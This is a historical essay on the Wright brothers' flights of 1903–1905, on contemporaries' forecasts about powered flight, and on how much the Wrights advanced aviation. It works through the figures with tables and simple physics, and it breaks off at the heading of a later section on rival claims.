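Wilbur won the coin toss and made the first attempt on 14 December, down a 9-degree slope. The machine lifted after about 40 feet, but he let the nose rise too far and the machine stalled. It came down after 3½ seconds, 105 feet away and lower than where it had started. Repairs took two days.

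### 17 December 1903

That Thursday a cold north wind was blowing at more than 20 miles per hour. The brothers laid their 60-foot track on level sand and made four flights between half past ten and noon.

| Pilot | Time | Distance over the ground | Wind | Distance through the air at 31 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orville | 12 s | About 120 ft | 24–27 mph | 550 ft |
| Wilbur | Under 13 s | About 195 ft | Lighter | 590 ft |
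| Orville | 15 s | Just over 200 ft | Gusty | 680 ft |
| Wilbur | 59 s | 852 ft | 20–22 mph just before | 2,680 ft |

In the longest flight Wilbur covered 852 feet of ground in 59 seconds, only 14.4 feet per second, or about 10 miles per hour. But he was flying into the wind. The telegram the brothers sent home gave its speed as 21 miles per hour, or 30.8 feet per second:

distance through the air = 852 + (30.8 × 59) = about 2,670 feet

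The Wrights' last flight of 17 December 1903 covered about half a mile through the air. Wind readings differ, so estimates range from about 2,400 feet, for a wind of 18 miles per hour, to 2,900 feet, for the Weather Bureau's reading of 24.

Distance over the ground understates the machine's performance. Distance through the air is a better measure, because lift and drag depend on airspeed. An aeroplane needs the same power to stay level in a steady wind as in calm air, however slowly it moves over the ground. A glider with a lift-to-drag ratio of 8 would have lost more than 300 feet of height in half a mile of air. Wilbur started from level ground, so the engine's power must have kept the machine in the air.

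Time aloft alone would not have shown that the Wrights' aeroplane could fly under its own power, because the brothers had kept their old glider up for more than a minute in the autumn of 1903, often over one spot. A glider can stay up like this where the wind rises over a hill, but the powered flights were made over level ground.

Before the machine moved, the headwind gave it most of the airspeed it needed to fly, so it left the track at a ground speed of 7 or 8 miles per hour.

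The machine was hard to control. The elevator was hinged too near its centre and tended to swing too far each way, so on the first flight Orville rose suddenly to about ten feet and then darted towards the ground. On the third, a gust tipped him sideways, and he corrected so strongly that the opposite wing struck the ground first. On Wilbur's last flight, the machine rose and fell for 300 feet, steadied for the next 400 or 500, then began pitching again and hit the sand. Culick adds that the machine was not only unstable in pitch but also tended to spiral, which doubled an error in about two seconds, and that a pilot concentrating on pitch could lose control of the spiral.

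A gust overturned the machine soon afterwards and ended the season. The four flights had lasted about 99 seconds in all, and none included a turn.

### Huffman Prairie

In 1904 the brothers moved to Huffman Prairie, an 85-acre pasture eight miles east of Dayton. They built a stronger machine of the same design with a larger engine, which Hobbs puts at no more than 21 horsepower and Culick at 20 to 25. Reporters came to the first trial, when the wind was only three or four miles per hour. The engine ran badly, and the machine slid off the end of the track without rising.

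Without a strong wind, the machine had to gain nearly all its speed on the track. Bringing an 800-pound machine to 24 miles per hour takes about 15,400 foot-pounds of energy, but a thrust of 130 pounds over 60 feet supplies at most 7,800. A longer track helped, but take-offs still often failed. The brothers then built a launcher in which a heavy weight fell from a tower and pulled the machine forward by a rope. A 1,000-pound weight falling 15 feet releases 15,000 foot-pounds, so even a simple launcher could supply the missing energy.

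Wilbur flew the first full circle on 20 September 1904. Two later flights that year covered nearly three miles each, the longer in 5 minutes 4 seconds, according to a letter from the Wright Cycle Co. (1905).

The machine still pitched up and down. The brothers first moved the engine and pilot back, which made the pitching worse because the centre of gravity was already too far back. They soon reversed the change and later put 70 pounds of steel at the front, which reduced the pitching. After a crash on 14 July 1905, they enlarged the elevator by about 73% and moved it farther forward. Culick points out that this made the machine less stable in theory, but the larger surface resisted rapid pitching, which gave the pilot more time to correct an error.

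Turns were more dangerous, because the pilot sometimes could not level the wings again and the machine circled into the ground. The drooping wing tips, kept from the 1902 glider, made the machine tighten its turns, so the brothers removed the droop in late 1904. They put some back in 1905, then took it out for good that September. They also enlarged the rudder and separated its control from the wing warping.

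None of these changes removed the main cause, which was loss of speed. In a banked turn, the wings must support the machine and also pull it round the circle. A machine flying at 35 miles per hour round a circle of 150 feet radius has to bank at about 29 degrees, and its wings must lift 14% more than its weight. That raises the lowest safe speed from about 27.5 miles per hour to 29.4. The inner wing tip also travels about 12% slower than the middle of the machine, so the wing loses over a fifth of its lift there. If the pilot warps the inner wing to a larger angle to raise it, he may stall it.

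During one flight in 1905 the machine tilted up and slid towards a thorn tree. The pilot turned it downward to land, the left wing tore off some branches, and he flew back to the starting point. Wilbur worked out the cause on 28 September. A pilot who understood the problem could correct it without any new parts, by lowering the nose a little and regaining speed before trying to level the wings.

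On 26 September Orville flew for 18 minutes, until his fuel ran out. On 5 October Wilbur circled the field for about 38 minutes and covered roughly 24 miles, according to HistoryCentral's *Wilbur Wright Flies for 38 Minutes*.

### The case for 1905

The brothers had already claimed success that January, when they told a congressman in a letter that, after 105 flights in 1904, they had a machine "fitted for practical use" (Wright and Wright, 1905). The claim was premature, because they still could not always come out of a turn. Wilbur later testified that they felt ready to sell machines only when they had understood the stalls.

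Invention & Technology's *How The Airplane Learned To Fly* calls the Wrights' 1903 machine possibly the worst aeroplane ever to fly. It counts 154 flights at Huffman Prairie. If 105 of those were in 1904, the other 49 were in 1905.

| | 1903 | 1904 | 1905 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flights | 4 | 105 | 49 |
| Longest time | 59 seconds | About 5 minutes | About 38 minutes |
| Farthest through the air | Half a mile | Nearly 3 miles | About 24 miles |
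| Turns | None | Full circles, not always under control | Repeated circuits |

The flight counts include many failures. Culick reckons that the brothers attempted about 150 take-offs up to October 1905 but landed successfully only about 100 times.

A practical aeroplane has to go where the pilot wants, return, and land fit to fly again. The 1903 machine had done none of this reliably, but by October 1905 the Wrights had one that could circle until it ran short of fuel. By this test, 1905 is the better date for the first practical aeroplane. The 1905 machine still needed a track for takeoff and carried only one man, lying down, but the Wrights could remove these limits without solving another basic problem of flight. In 1908 they fitted the same machine with two seats and a larger engine to prepare for an Army contract that required a passenger and fuel for 125 miles.

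### The patent and the end of flying

The brothers had applied for a patent before they flew with an engine, and received it in 1906. It covered the combined control of roll and yaw, which they had worked out on the 1902 glider, but not the engine, propellers, front elevator or general shape of the machine.

When the Wrights began making long flights in the autumn of 1905, their patent was still pending and anyone could watch from the road. Electric trams passed the field every hour. Newspapers had paid little attention, partly because airships had already stayed up longer, but crowds were starting to gather. According to American Heritage, the Wrights stopped the flights because they feared that flying in public would reveal too much.

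The Wrights wanted to protect a possible sale. In March they had offered the War Department a scouting machine that would have to pass a ten-mile trial, and in October they raised the distance to fifty miles. On 7 November they took the aeroplane apart, and the next day Wright told Chanute that they did not plan any more experiments at the field. They spent the next two years building machines and looking for buyers, and did not fly again until May 1908.

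## What contemporaries predicted, 1809–1908

By the time the Wrights took their aeroplane apart in November 1905, believers had been predicting since 1809 that flight would come soon. The best-known sceptics wrote in the seven years before the 1903 flights at Kitty Hawk, two of them in the last ten weeks. Hardly anyone on either side named a year, so their reasons matter as much as their conclusions.

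### The believers

In 1809 Cayley was "perfectly confident" that flight would "soon be brought home to man's general convenience". He expected families to travel with their goods at 20 to 100 miles per hour, more safely than by sea, and thought a large enough engine could carry 500 people. He was right about the speeds. He thought flight needed only some skilled workmen and an engine more powerful for its weight than muscle. In the same paper he remarked "how leisurely fact follows theory", but he did not apply this to his own forecast.

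In 1843 the promoters of Henson's aerial steam carriage promised subscribers three times their investment. In 1847 a model of the carriage could not stay in the air.

The optimists of the 1890s had better grounds for their predictions. In the *Conclusion* to his 1894 book, Chanute divided flight into ten problems and judged that all of them could be solved. He wrote that once somebody had solved equilibrium, people would probably fly, "perhaps at no very distant day". They would use fixed, arched wings, first on the wind alone and later with a motor. He expected speeds of 40 to 60 miles per hour soon after the first successful powered flight. He also thought flying machines would seldom carry more than ten passengers and would make wars less frequent.

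Chanute also reported that Maxim hoped to lift seven tons with 5,500 square feet of wing, or about 2.5 pounds per square foot. Maxim's 1894 trial gave almost exactly that loading, so he forecast the lift accurately, although he did not fly.

Langley was the most confident. In 1897, after his models had flown, he wrote in *McClure's Magazine* that "the great universal highway overhead" would soon be open. The Wright brothers flew within seven years, but Langley's own attempts at piloted flight failed.

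### Kelvin, Melville and the cost of leaving the ground

In a deposition quoted in Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears*, Wilbur Wright later testified that people had treated human flight as "the standard of impossibility". The sentence most often cited as proof of this attitude, "Heavier than air flying machines are impossible", is attributed to the physicist Lord Kelvin. Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* finds no authentic source for it, although GreenBiz's *Quote for Sept. 22, 2010* printed it with the date 1895.

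In December 1896 Kelvin declined to join the Aeronautical Society, writing to Baden Baden-Powell that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". He gave no reasons in the letter. Baden-Powell, an army officer who flew man-lifting kites, had set out to revive the society, which by Lienhard's account had shrunk to three members. In a newspaper interview in April 1902, twenty months before Orville Wright flew, Kelvin went further and said that no aeroplane would ever be practically successful.

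George Melville, the US Navy's engineer-in-chief, did give a reason in 1901, the long record of failure. In a passage reprinted by Futility Closet (2012), he wrote that, on a commercial solution, man was "no nearer fulfillment than he was ages ago". This was already false as a statement about progress, since steam plants had become several times lighter within fifteen years and Langley's models had flown. Melville was cautious about other new machines too. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Rear Admiral George Wallace Melville* (1948) reports that he still had doubts about submarines in April 1901, although the Navy was building them.

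George Sutherland's objection, also from 1901, was cost. In a passage quoted in *visions of air-ships hovering over a doomed city* (2011), he called it foolish to give up solid ground and pay for the power to overcome gravity. Chanute had calculated that the 300 horsepower Maxim needed to lift seven tons could move 350 to 700 tons by rail or water. He concluded that flying would be expensive but that people would pay for the speed and for access to remote places, which fairly describes early air transport.

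### Newcomb's cube law

Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers, argued the case against flight most fully. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (September 1901), he maintained that a machine able to carry a man would require "some new metal or some new force". He expanded the argument in a second article, which he reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) dates the second article to 22 October 1903.

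Newcomb's main premise was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its wing area fourfold but its weight eightfold. This was sound, and Manly knew it too. Newcomb thought the engine's power would grow by a factor between those two. In 1901 he therefore expected the first successful flying machine to be the smallest possible one, built by a watchmaker and carrying nothing heavier than an insect.

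In 1903 he imagined a machine that fits in a watch case and can just carry a button. Doubled in size, it might carry two or three. He did not work out what happens next, but his assumptions are enough to do so. If m is the weight of the first machine, b the weight of a button and n the number of doublings, then at an unchanged speed

load = 4ⁿ × (m + b) − 8ⁿ × m

If a flying machine that can just carry one button weighs a quarter as much as the button, it can carry three buttons when its dimensions are doubled and four when they are doubled again, but after a third doubling it cannot lift itself. By this reasoning nothing much bigger than a dinner plate should fly, yet Langley's 14-foot model had flown more than half a mile in 1896.

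The mistake is the unchanged speed. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a larger copy can make up for its heavier wing loading by flying faster. With the same lift-to-drag ratio and propeller efficiency, the penalty looks like this:

| Size of copy | Wing area | Weight | Speed needed | Power needed | Power needed per pound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 1.4 | 11 | 1.4 |
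| 4 | 16 | 64 | 2 | 128 | 2 |

Larger machines do need more power per pound, and their size also makes the structure harder to keep light. But doubling a machine's dimensions raises the power needed per pound by only about 40%, while the weight of steam plants had fallen from 60 pounds per horsepower to 8 between about 1886 and 1892. Whether a man-sized machine could fly depended on actual weights and powers, and Newcomb's articles give almost no figures for either.

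In the second article, Newcomb conceded that with enough speed a plane could "bear any required weight", and that one ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet per second. He objected that the pilot could never stop: "Once he stops he falls a dead mass." But his plane needed such a high speed because its wing was tiny. The Wrights' aeroplane had 510 square feet of wing and flew at about 45 feet per second. Chanute had described in 1894 how a pilot might land like a bird, by tilting the machine back to lose speed just before touching down, and by 1903 glider pilots had landed thousands of times. Newcomb also feared that any engine failure would be fatal, but a pilot can glide down without power.

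Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a designer could also get around the law by making a large machine that was in effect many small ones. Newcomb accepted this and said that his law applied only to exact copies. He asked how anyone would combine the forces of the small machines, a fair question that Chanute had partly answered with his trussed biplane in 1896. Newcomb still concluded that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances, and he called the demonstration as complete as that of any physical fact, although a law about exact copies cannot support that conclusion.

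Chanute also accepted the cube law, and inferred from it that experimenters should build the smallest machine that would carry one man. That was good advice, but the law also led him to his limit of ten passengers. Later builders exceeded that limit with stronger materials and higher speeds.

Newcomb also argued, without relying on scaling, that people almost never solve a problem on which their predecessors have worked in vain unless they discover some new agency. Flight had fascinated people for as long as squaring the circle, which mathematicians had proved impossible. The obvious reply is that birds fly, and the Wrights drew hope from how many differently built animals do. Newcomb answered that a bird does not have to carry a 150-pound pilot as dead weight. His rule was a reasonable starting point, but he counted years of longing as years of work, and at least two thirds of the work on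 flight before 1903 came after 1880.

### One to ten million years

*The New York Times* published the editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* on 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's machine first fell into the Potomac. The writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to fly well, and one with no wings ten thousand. The writer concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working machine in "from one million to ten million years".

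Both figures are a thousand times those for the bird. The editorial gives no calculation for that factor, only the idea that a bird helps its own evolution by trying to fly, while a machine is passive matter. It was more a joke at Langley's expense than a forecast. Its only practical argument was that workshops could not build a flying machine as accurately as mathematicians could design it. The Wrights flew 69 days later in a machine made of spruce and cloth.

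Newcomb's second article also opens with Langley's failure. Both writers were reacting to the same accident that October, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be.

### Wilbur's fifty years

Wilbur Wright accepted a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France in Paris on 5 November 1908. In his speech, as Aviation Quotations gives it, he confessed that he had told Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". He said the shock of being so wrong had kept him from making predictions ever since.

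In another version, quoted in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, Wilbur recalled saying that men would fly some day, but not "within our lifetime". He was 34 in 1901, so this is roughly the same forecast. Orville later remembered the prediction as "Not within a thousand years". Wilbur's two versions are similar enough that he probably did say something like this, and the thousand years looks like an exaggeration.

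Wilbur Wright made the remark on the train home after the brothers left Kitty Hawk on 22 August 1901, according to *Not Within a Thousand Years*, an account on a Wright brothers history site. The season had brought poor lift and failed turns, and one crash had thrown him through the elevator and cut his forehead. Their sister Katharine wrote that they "haven't had much to say about flying".

Wright's next actions do not fit a considered forecast of fifty years. Chanute's invitation to lecture arrived about a week later, and Katharine persuaded him to accept. In the lecture, on 18 September, he called every difficulty except balance and steering minor. He gave no date for solving balance and steering, so the lecture does not strictly contradict the remark. But he then spent the autumn measuring wings, which would be odd if he expected no success for half a century.

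Wright also kept making predictions. In January 1908 he had told Chanute that governments would each spend many times $200,000 on flying machines within fifteen years, and the First World War soon proved him right. In the Paris speech itself, he said aviation's future was certain to be "magnificent". Twelve days later a London magazine printed his opinion that the future of aviation lay in military use, according to Centennial of Flight's *Wright Brothers Bibliography*.

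### Disbelief after the flights

Many people went on doubting flight after it had happened. In January 1906 *Scientific American* questioned the Wrights' reports of long flights because American reporters would surely have found out about them. Its editors wrote to witnesses and accepted the flights that spring. In *They Wouldn't Believe*, Kelly (1955) argues that journalists could not believe the news and later hid their embarrassment by blaming the brothers' secrecy. Kelly was the Wrights' authorised biographer and may be too kind to them, since they stopped flying in 1905 partly to avoid being watched. Until then, however, they had flown in plain view.

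In France, Ernest Archdeacon, a wealthy patron of aviation, dismissed the Wrights' claims at a dinner in November 1907, in terms that Chanute called "outrageous". The doubts cost the brothers money. Wright wrote in January 1908 that their real difficulty had been convincing army officials that any aeroplane could be practical, and that the failures of French experimenters hurt them more than the successes did.

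Wilbur's public flights near Le Mans that August settled the question for most people who saw them. One visitor admitted in a lecture, *Wilbur Wright*, to having doubted until then. Some sceptics now argued instead that such machines would never amount to much. In *Tesla on Aeroplanes* (1908), Tesla played down the latest flights and expected a different kind of machine to succeed. The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) reported that Newcomb still did not think anyone had made great practical progress. After Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York in stages in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's own "demonstration" against him.

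### How good were the forecasts?

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Time until the flights of December 1903 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 1809 | "Soon" | 94 years |
| Henson's promoters | 1843 | Soon enough to repay investors | 60 years |
| Chanute | 1894 | "Perhaps at no very distant day" | 9 years |
| Kelvin | 1896 | No faith in it | 7 years |
| Langley | 1897 | Soon | 6 years |
| Wilbur Wright | August 1901 | Not for fifty years | 2 years 4 months |
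| Newcomb | September 1901 | Not without a new metal or force | 2 years 3 months |
| *New York Times* | October 1903 | One to ten million years | 69 days |

These forecasts are a biased sample of what people expected, because writers collect failed ones for being funny. In the same month that he dismissed aeroplanes, Kelvin correctly predicted that wireless telegraphy across the oceans would soon succeed (The Spectator, 1902). In his 1901 article, Newcomb also mocked, rightly, a scheme funded by Congress to make rain in Texas with dynamite.

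Optimists who were wrong are easier to forget. Flying Cars and Food Pills collects newspaper stories about Gustave Whitehead, who drew hundreds of spectators to Jersey City in October 1897 but did not fly because the wind had shifted. The Hawera & Normanby Star's *Santos Dumont's Prophecy* (1902) reports that the Brazilian airship pilot Santos-Dumont predicted airships would carry 1,000 passengers from New York to France in two days, which none ever did.

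People can defend almost anything by quoting only the sceptics' mistakes. investingLive has used the *Times* editorial in an argument about AI. *Historical Perspective*, on a website about a supposed perpetual-motion wheel, uses Newcomb's error to suggest that physicists may also be wrong about the wheel.

Active experimenters seem to have predicted better than outsiders after about 1890. Chanute and Wilbur Wright both identified balance as the main remaining problem, and Chanute correctly expected that wings would be fixed and arched and that gliding would come before engines. Newcomb's second article discusses Langley and Maxim but not gliding, where most of the recent progress had been.

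However, experimenters, including Cayley and Henson, were also bound to be optimists, since few people spend years on something they think impossible. Someone who predicted every year from 1809 that flight would come soon would eventually have been right, so Chanute deserves more credit for his account of what was missing than for his hopeful date.

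## When flight would have come without the Wrights

Several people flew before they had seen the Wrights fly. In France, Alberto Santos-Dumont covered 220 metres in November 1906, and Henri Farman flew round a one-kilometre course in January 1908. If they had worked independently of the Wrights, these dates would show roughly when flight would have come without them. But experimenters in France had been hearing about the Wrights' gliders since 1902, so any estimate depends on what they learned and whether they used it.

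### What Chanute told the French

Ferdinand Ferber, a French artillery captain, began gliding independently of the Wrights. Culick dates his first gliding tests to 1899 and counts him among Lilienthal's followers. By 1902 he had built a crude copy of the Wrights' 1901 glider, according to *The French Connection*, a page on a Wright brothers history site. Simanaitis (2014) reports that he added a 6-horsepower engine that year, half the power the Wrights had in 1903.

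On 2 April 1903 Chanute spoke to the Aéro-Club in Paris about the Wrights' gliding. That month the journal *L'Aérophile* printed a summary that revealed how the Wrights controlled roll. Chanute explained that the pilot pulled cords that warped one side of the wing and turned the rear rudder at the same time. The German Patent Office later cited a shorter report of the same talk when it nullified the main claim of the Wrights' German patent. In August 1903 Chanute also published plans of the 1902 glider.

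A reader of the summary could still miss the point, because it presented the Wrights as Chanute's "devoted collaborators", flying modified versions of his own machines, and described the pilot's lying flat as the essential change. Chanute did not fully understand the system either. He had watched the Wrights circle in 1904, but in January 1908 he was still unsure how they stopped their aeroplane from skidding in a turn.

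The talk roused the French. Ernest Archdeacon asked whether the homeland of the Montgolfiers, who had built the first hot-air balloons, would suffer the shame of seeing foreigners make the final discovery. By the end of January 1904, after brief news reports of the powered flights, the French were building at least six gliders of the 1902 type, according to Kelly's biography of the Wrights on Dayton History Books.

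The copies flew badly. Archdeacon's builders altered the published plans to suit French ideas, and neither his glider nor Ferber's had wing warping. At Berck in April 1904 Ferber covered 9 metres, and his pupil Gabriel Voisin once stayed up for 5¼ seconds, as Chanute told Wilbur. Robert Esnault-Pelterie fitted his Wright-type glider of 1904 with a pair of small movable surfaces ahead of the wings, which worked as ailerons to control roll. But nobody in France practised gliding as the Wrights had. Gibbs-Smith, in American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe To Fly*, argues that the French misread the Wrights' clues, failed to match their glides, and concluded that the Wrights had achieved little.

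Up to 1905, the French got encouragement and a general layout from the Wrights, but very little of the knowledge that had made the 1902 glider work. In October 1905, one French writer calculated that Archdeacon's aeroplane would need 40 horsepower. It could not carry an engine that powerful, and Chanute supposed that Archdeacon would have to stop.

### Flying on horsepower

Within a year Santos-Dumont was flying with an engine that exceeded that power. Léon Levavasseur had developed light "Antoinette" engines of 24 and 50 horsepower, which Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company, a history website, calls the mainstay of Europe's first years of aviation. Santos-Dumont's biplane, the *14-bis*, flew 60 metres on 23 October 1906 and 220 metres on 12 November, using 50 horsepower.

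Santos-Dumont's aeroplane was extremely inefficient, lifting only about 10 pounds per horsepower, compared with about 60 for the Wrights' machine. In that aeroplane, an engine like the Wrights', which weighed 15 pounds per horsepower, could not have lifted even its own weight. Santos-Dumont could do without good wing data or an efficient propeller because Levavasseur had made the engine so light.

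Santos-Dumont owed the Wrights less than most of the others did. He built his wings from cells like those of Hargrave's box kites and set them in a steep V to resist rolling. For the November flight he added ailerons, which he moved with a harness on his body. Scientific American says he worked independently of the Wrights. But he had heard about them at the St Louis exposition in 1904, and he took up aeroplanes in Paris, where people had been talking about American gliders for three years.

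Chanute, in *Wright Brothers' Motor Flyer*, counted more than twenty flying machines built and tried in 1906, mostly in France. He judged Santos-Dumont "hardly as far advanced" as the Wrights had been at the end of 1903. By that judgment, the best flyer in Europe was at least three years behind. No one in Europe stayed up for a full minute until November 1907.

On 13 January 1908 Farman won a prize for flying a closed circuit of one kilometre in a biplane built by Gabriel Voisin and his brother. Gabriel had taken his first flying lesson on Archdeacon's version of the Wright glider, but the biplane had no roll control, so Farman turned with the rudder.

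A rudder can be enough if the turn is wide. It swings the nose round, the outer wing moves faster and lifts more, and the machine banks a little by itself. The bank needed for a steady turn is

tan (bank angle) = speed² ÷ (gravity × radius)

At 30 miles per hour, an airplane must bank about 7 degrees to fly a circle of 500 feet radius. The tight turn at Huffman Prairie, calculated earlier, required 29 degrees. Farman could fly around a post in calm air, but he had no quick way to raise a wing that a gust had pushed down.

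### Ailerons in America

Alexander Graham Bell's Aerial Experiment Association, founded in 1907, followed the Wrights' work closely. Bell's *Letter to Mabel*, written to his wife, shows that he was reading *L'Aérophile*'s reports on them in 1906. The group's secretary, Thomas Selfridge, asked the brothers for technical data on 15 January 1908. They replied three days later, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wilbur and Orville Wright*. IPWatchdog's *A Poor History of Wright Brothers Concludes they were Patent Trolls*, an article defending the Wrights, says they reportedly referred Selfridge to their patents and publications. The Wrights' American patent describes moving the outer parts of the wings to different angles, in words broad enough to cover ailerons.

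The group nevertheless built its first powered machine, the *Red Wing*, without roll control. It crashed in March 1908. Bell then suggested a flap, or aileron, at each wing tip, moved by a harness when the pilot leaned, as Best Breezes' *The White Wing* describes. The next machine flew 1,017 feet with ailerons that May, according to *Bell's Boys*. Glenn Curtiss designed the third, the *June Bug*, which had ailerons, a rudder, and elevators at the front and back, according to *The June Bug*. In July 1908 he flew it more than a kilometre.

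The association went from a crash to working ailerons in about two months, which suggests that people who can take off under power soon discover that they need to control roll. The association might not have found a solution as quickly without the Wrights' patent to read.

John Montgomery's experiments with twisting wings are better evidence on that question, if Culick is right to date them to the 1890s. Montgomery's gliders also flew circles. He died in a crash in 1911 before building the powered aeroplane he had planned. He had not dealt with the special difficulties of powered flight, but he was someone other than the Wrights who had worked on both roll control and turning.

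### After Le Mans

On 8 August 1908 Wilbur took off from a racecourse near Le Mans, banked, flew two circuits and landed. Over the next few months in France he made more than a hundred flights, spent over 25 hours in the air and carried passengers about 60 times. His longest flight lasted more than two hours. One spectator said, "We are as children compared with the Wrights".

French pilots had read about wing warping five years earlier, but now they saw what a pilot could do with it. Farman added ailerons to his Voisin that autumn. Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel on 25 July 1909 in a monoplane with wing warping.

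| Date | Aircraft | Result | Control of roll | Connection with the Wrights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1904 | Archdeacon's glider | 9 metres | None | Built from plans of the 1902 glider |
| 1904 | Esnault-Pelterie's glider | No important flights | Early ailerons | Based on Wright designs |
| Late 1906 | Santos-Dumont's *14-bis* | 60 m, then 220 m | V-shaped wings; ailerons added in November | Knew of their work; different design |
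| January 1908 | Farman's Voisin | 1 km circuit | None | Builder had learned on a Wright-type glider |
| July 1908 | Curtiss's *June Bug* | Over 1 km | Ailerons | Group had written to the Wrights |
| July 1909 | Blériot's monoplane | English Channel | Wing warping | Followed the Le Mans flights |

*The French Connection* argues that the French developed successful powered aeroplanes only after the Wrights had shown them how to control one. That is fair if "successful" means practical, but too strong for powered flight in general, because Farman had flown his circuit nearly seven months before Wilbur Wright flew at Le Mans.

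### Pilcher's triplane

Some writers think the aeroplane could have come before 1903. Gibbs-Smith believed that Percy Pilcher might have rivalled the Wrights if he had lived. In 1899 Pilcher had a triplane and an engine of about 4 horsepower. The engine weighed only 40 pounds, according to the Engineering Hall of Fame's *Percy Sinclair Pilcher*. He planned to show the triplane to possible backers on 30 September. According to the Royal Aeronautical Society, the crankshaft broke a few days earlier, so he flew his old glider instead and crashed fatally.

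For a documentary (BBC, 2003), a team rebuilt the triplane from surviving fragments of the design, since nobody has found a drawing or photograph of the complete machine. It flew for 7 seconds on the first attempt. After a crash and repairs, it flew for 1 minute 25 seconds, longer than Wilbur's best flight of 17 December 1903.

However, the team had made many changes to Pilcher's design. A scale model with Pilcher's wings came down one foot for every three it travelled, and wind-tunnel tests showed too little lift. The builders therefore filled in large gaps that Pilcher had left in the wings, which added 12 per cent to their area. They also enlarged the tail, fitted a small modern engine, hung the pilot from a swinging seat and installed wing warping. Bill Brooks, the test pilot, expected not to need the warping on a calm day but had it for safety.

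Brooks later judged Pilcher's own engine too weak. The formula used earlier for Maxim and the Wrights supports him. Suppose the triplane had a lift-to-drag ratio of 5, flew at 20 miles per hour, and had a propeller as good as Maxim's, about 60% efficient:

weight carried per horsepower = 375 × 5 × 0.6 ÷ 20 = 56 pounds

Four horsepower would carry 225 pounds. A 145-pound pilot and the engine together weigh 185 pounds, leaving 40 for a triplane, its propeller and its fuel. Lilienthal's standard glider alone weighed 44 pounds. A 7-horsepower engine with the same weight per horsepower would raise the total to 394 pounds and leave nearly 180 for the rest, which is plausible.

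So Pilcher would have needed a new engine, better-covered wings and probably some other changes. Brooks thinks he would have made them, and says in the BBC's *The brother and sister who tried to pioneer flight* that, given time, Pilcher would have been the first, or among the first, to succeed. A short, straight flight in calm air by 1901 or 1902 seems possible, but a practical aeroplane is much less likely, because Pilcher still relied on shifting his weight for control. He also had less experience of free flight than his reputation suggests. According to Mississippi State University's *Percy Pilcher*, he usually flew on a tow rope, which steadies a glider.

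Pilcher died before the Wrights built their first full-size glider, so he could not have taken their place. But his work shows that one capable engineer with little money could come fairly close to powered flight by 1899, and there might have been another like him.

### A few years or twenty?

Culick has no doubt that somebody else would have invented a successful aeroplane. He also thinks that only the Wrights saw how much of the control problem remained. Historians rarely use such judgements to estimate when someone else would have succeeded.

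Wayne Hale, a NASA manager, wrote that without the Wrights flight would have come "quite a lot later", and he imagined a delay of 20 years (Hale 2008). He argued that everyone else was trying to build a perfectly stable aeroplane, which he called impossible, while the Wrights deliberately built an unstable one. This argument is weak, because many successful aeroplanes have been stable and the Wrights' instability in pitch was an accident. Their rivals did neglect control, but a stable aeroplane can have controls too, and the *June Bug* had them before Wilbur flew in France.

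The Wrights expected a long lead. In October 1906 Wilbur told Chanute that nobody else would have a practical machine within five years. Chanute was less sure, and in January 1908 he still found the competition more threatening than Wilbur did. The forecast is hard to judge because Wilbur flew in front of his competitors before the five years were up, and they could then learn from him.

The main argument for a short delay is that Levavasseur did not need the Wrights to build a light engine, and by 1906 many people wanted to put one in an aeroplane. Silva de Mattos (2012), in *Open Source Philosophy and the Dawn of Aviation*, adds that the French pioneers shared whole designs, and credits this openness with Europe's lead over America before the First World War. Sharing probably did speed up improvements once machines were flying, but it had not helped the French with control, even though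 they had all been free to read about wing warping in 1903.

Some of the Wrights' apparent competition was a response to their work, and might have arrived later without them. Meyer finds from patents that inventors shifted towards fixed wings most sharply in 1903–05, before the Wrights' powered flights were widely known, which could suggest that aeroplanes were coming anyway. But those years also followed Chanute's talk, and Jarrett (2003), a historian of early aviation, credits the Wrights' published account of their gliding with ending a period of inactivity that the Europeans themselves admitted.

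### A range of dates

The standard used here for the first powered flight is Wilbur's best of 1903, about a minute in the air from level ground. Europeans reached it in November 1907. If news of the Wrights saved the Europeans no time, the first powered flight would have come in 1907 without the Wrights.

A late estimate for the first such flight is 1911. This assumes that nobody in France would have made a serious start until Santos-Dumont's engine had shown what was possible, near the end of 1906, and that the work would then have taken about four and a half years, as it did from Chanute's talk to November 1907.

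A practical aeroplane, judged by the test that the Wrights' 1905 machine passed, would have taken longer. The Wrights reached that standard 22 months after their first powered flights, but they had already learned to control roll and yaw on gliders. Four years passed between Wilbur's first failed turns in August 1901 and his explanation of the last turning problem in September 1905. Rivals who began to study turning only after they had flown might have needed two to four years.

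| Estimate | First powered flight of about a minute | Practical aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
| Actual date, with the Wrights | 1903 | 1905 |
| Early | 1907 | 1909 |
| Middle | 1909 | 1912 |
| Late | 1911 | 1915 |

On these assumptions, the Wrights brought the first powered flight forward by four to eight years and the practical aeroplane by four to ten. For the first flight, four years seems more likely than eight, because the Europeans got off the ground mostly through engine power and used little of what the Wrights had discovered. If the standard were lower, such as Orville's 12 seconds, the delay would be only three years, because Santos-Dumont met that standard in November 1906.

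The middle date is more plausible for the practical aeroplane. Without the Wrights, 1909 is probably too early, because they influenced both Bell's group and the French at the stage when control mattered. But a twenty-year delay seems too long, because dozens of people would have had to keep taking off and tipping over until the mid-1920s without working out how to raise a low wing.

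## Rival claims to the first flight, 1874–2026

Taking off from level ground and staying up for about a minute is a strict standard, and only one of the Wrights' flights on 17 December 1903 met it. People who credit someone else with the first flight usually apply a different standard or accept weaker evidence.

### Seven tests

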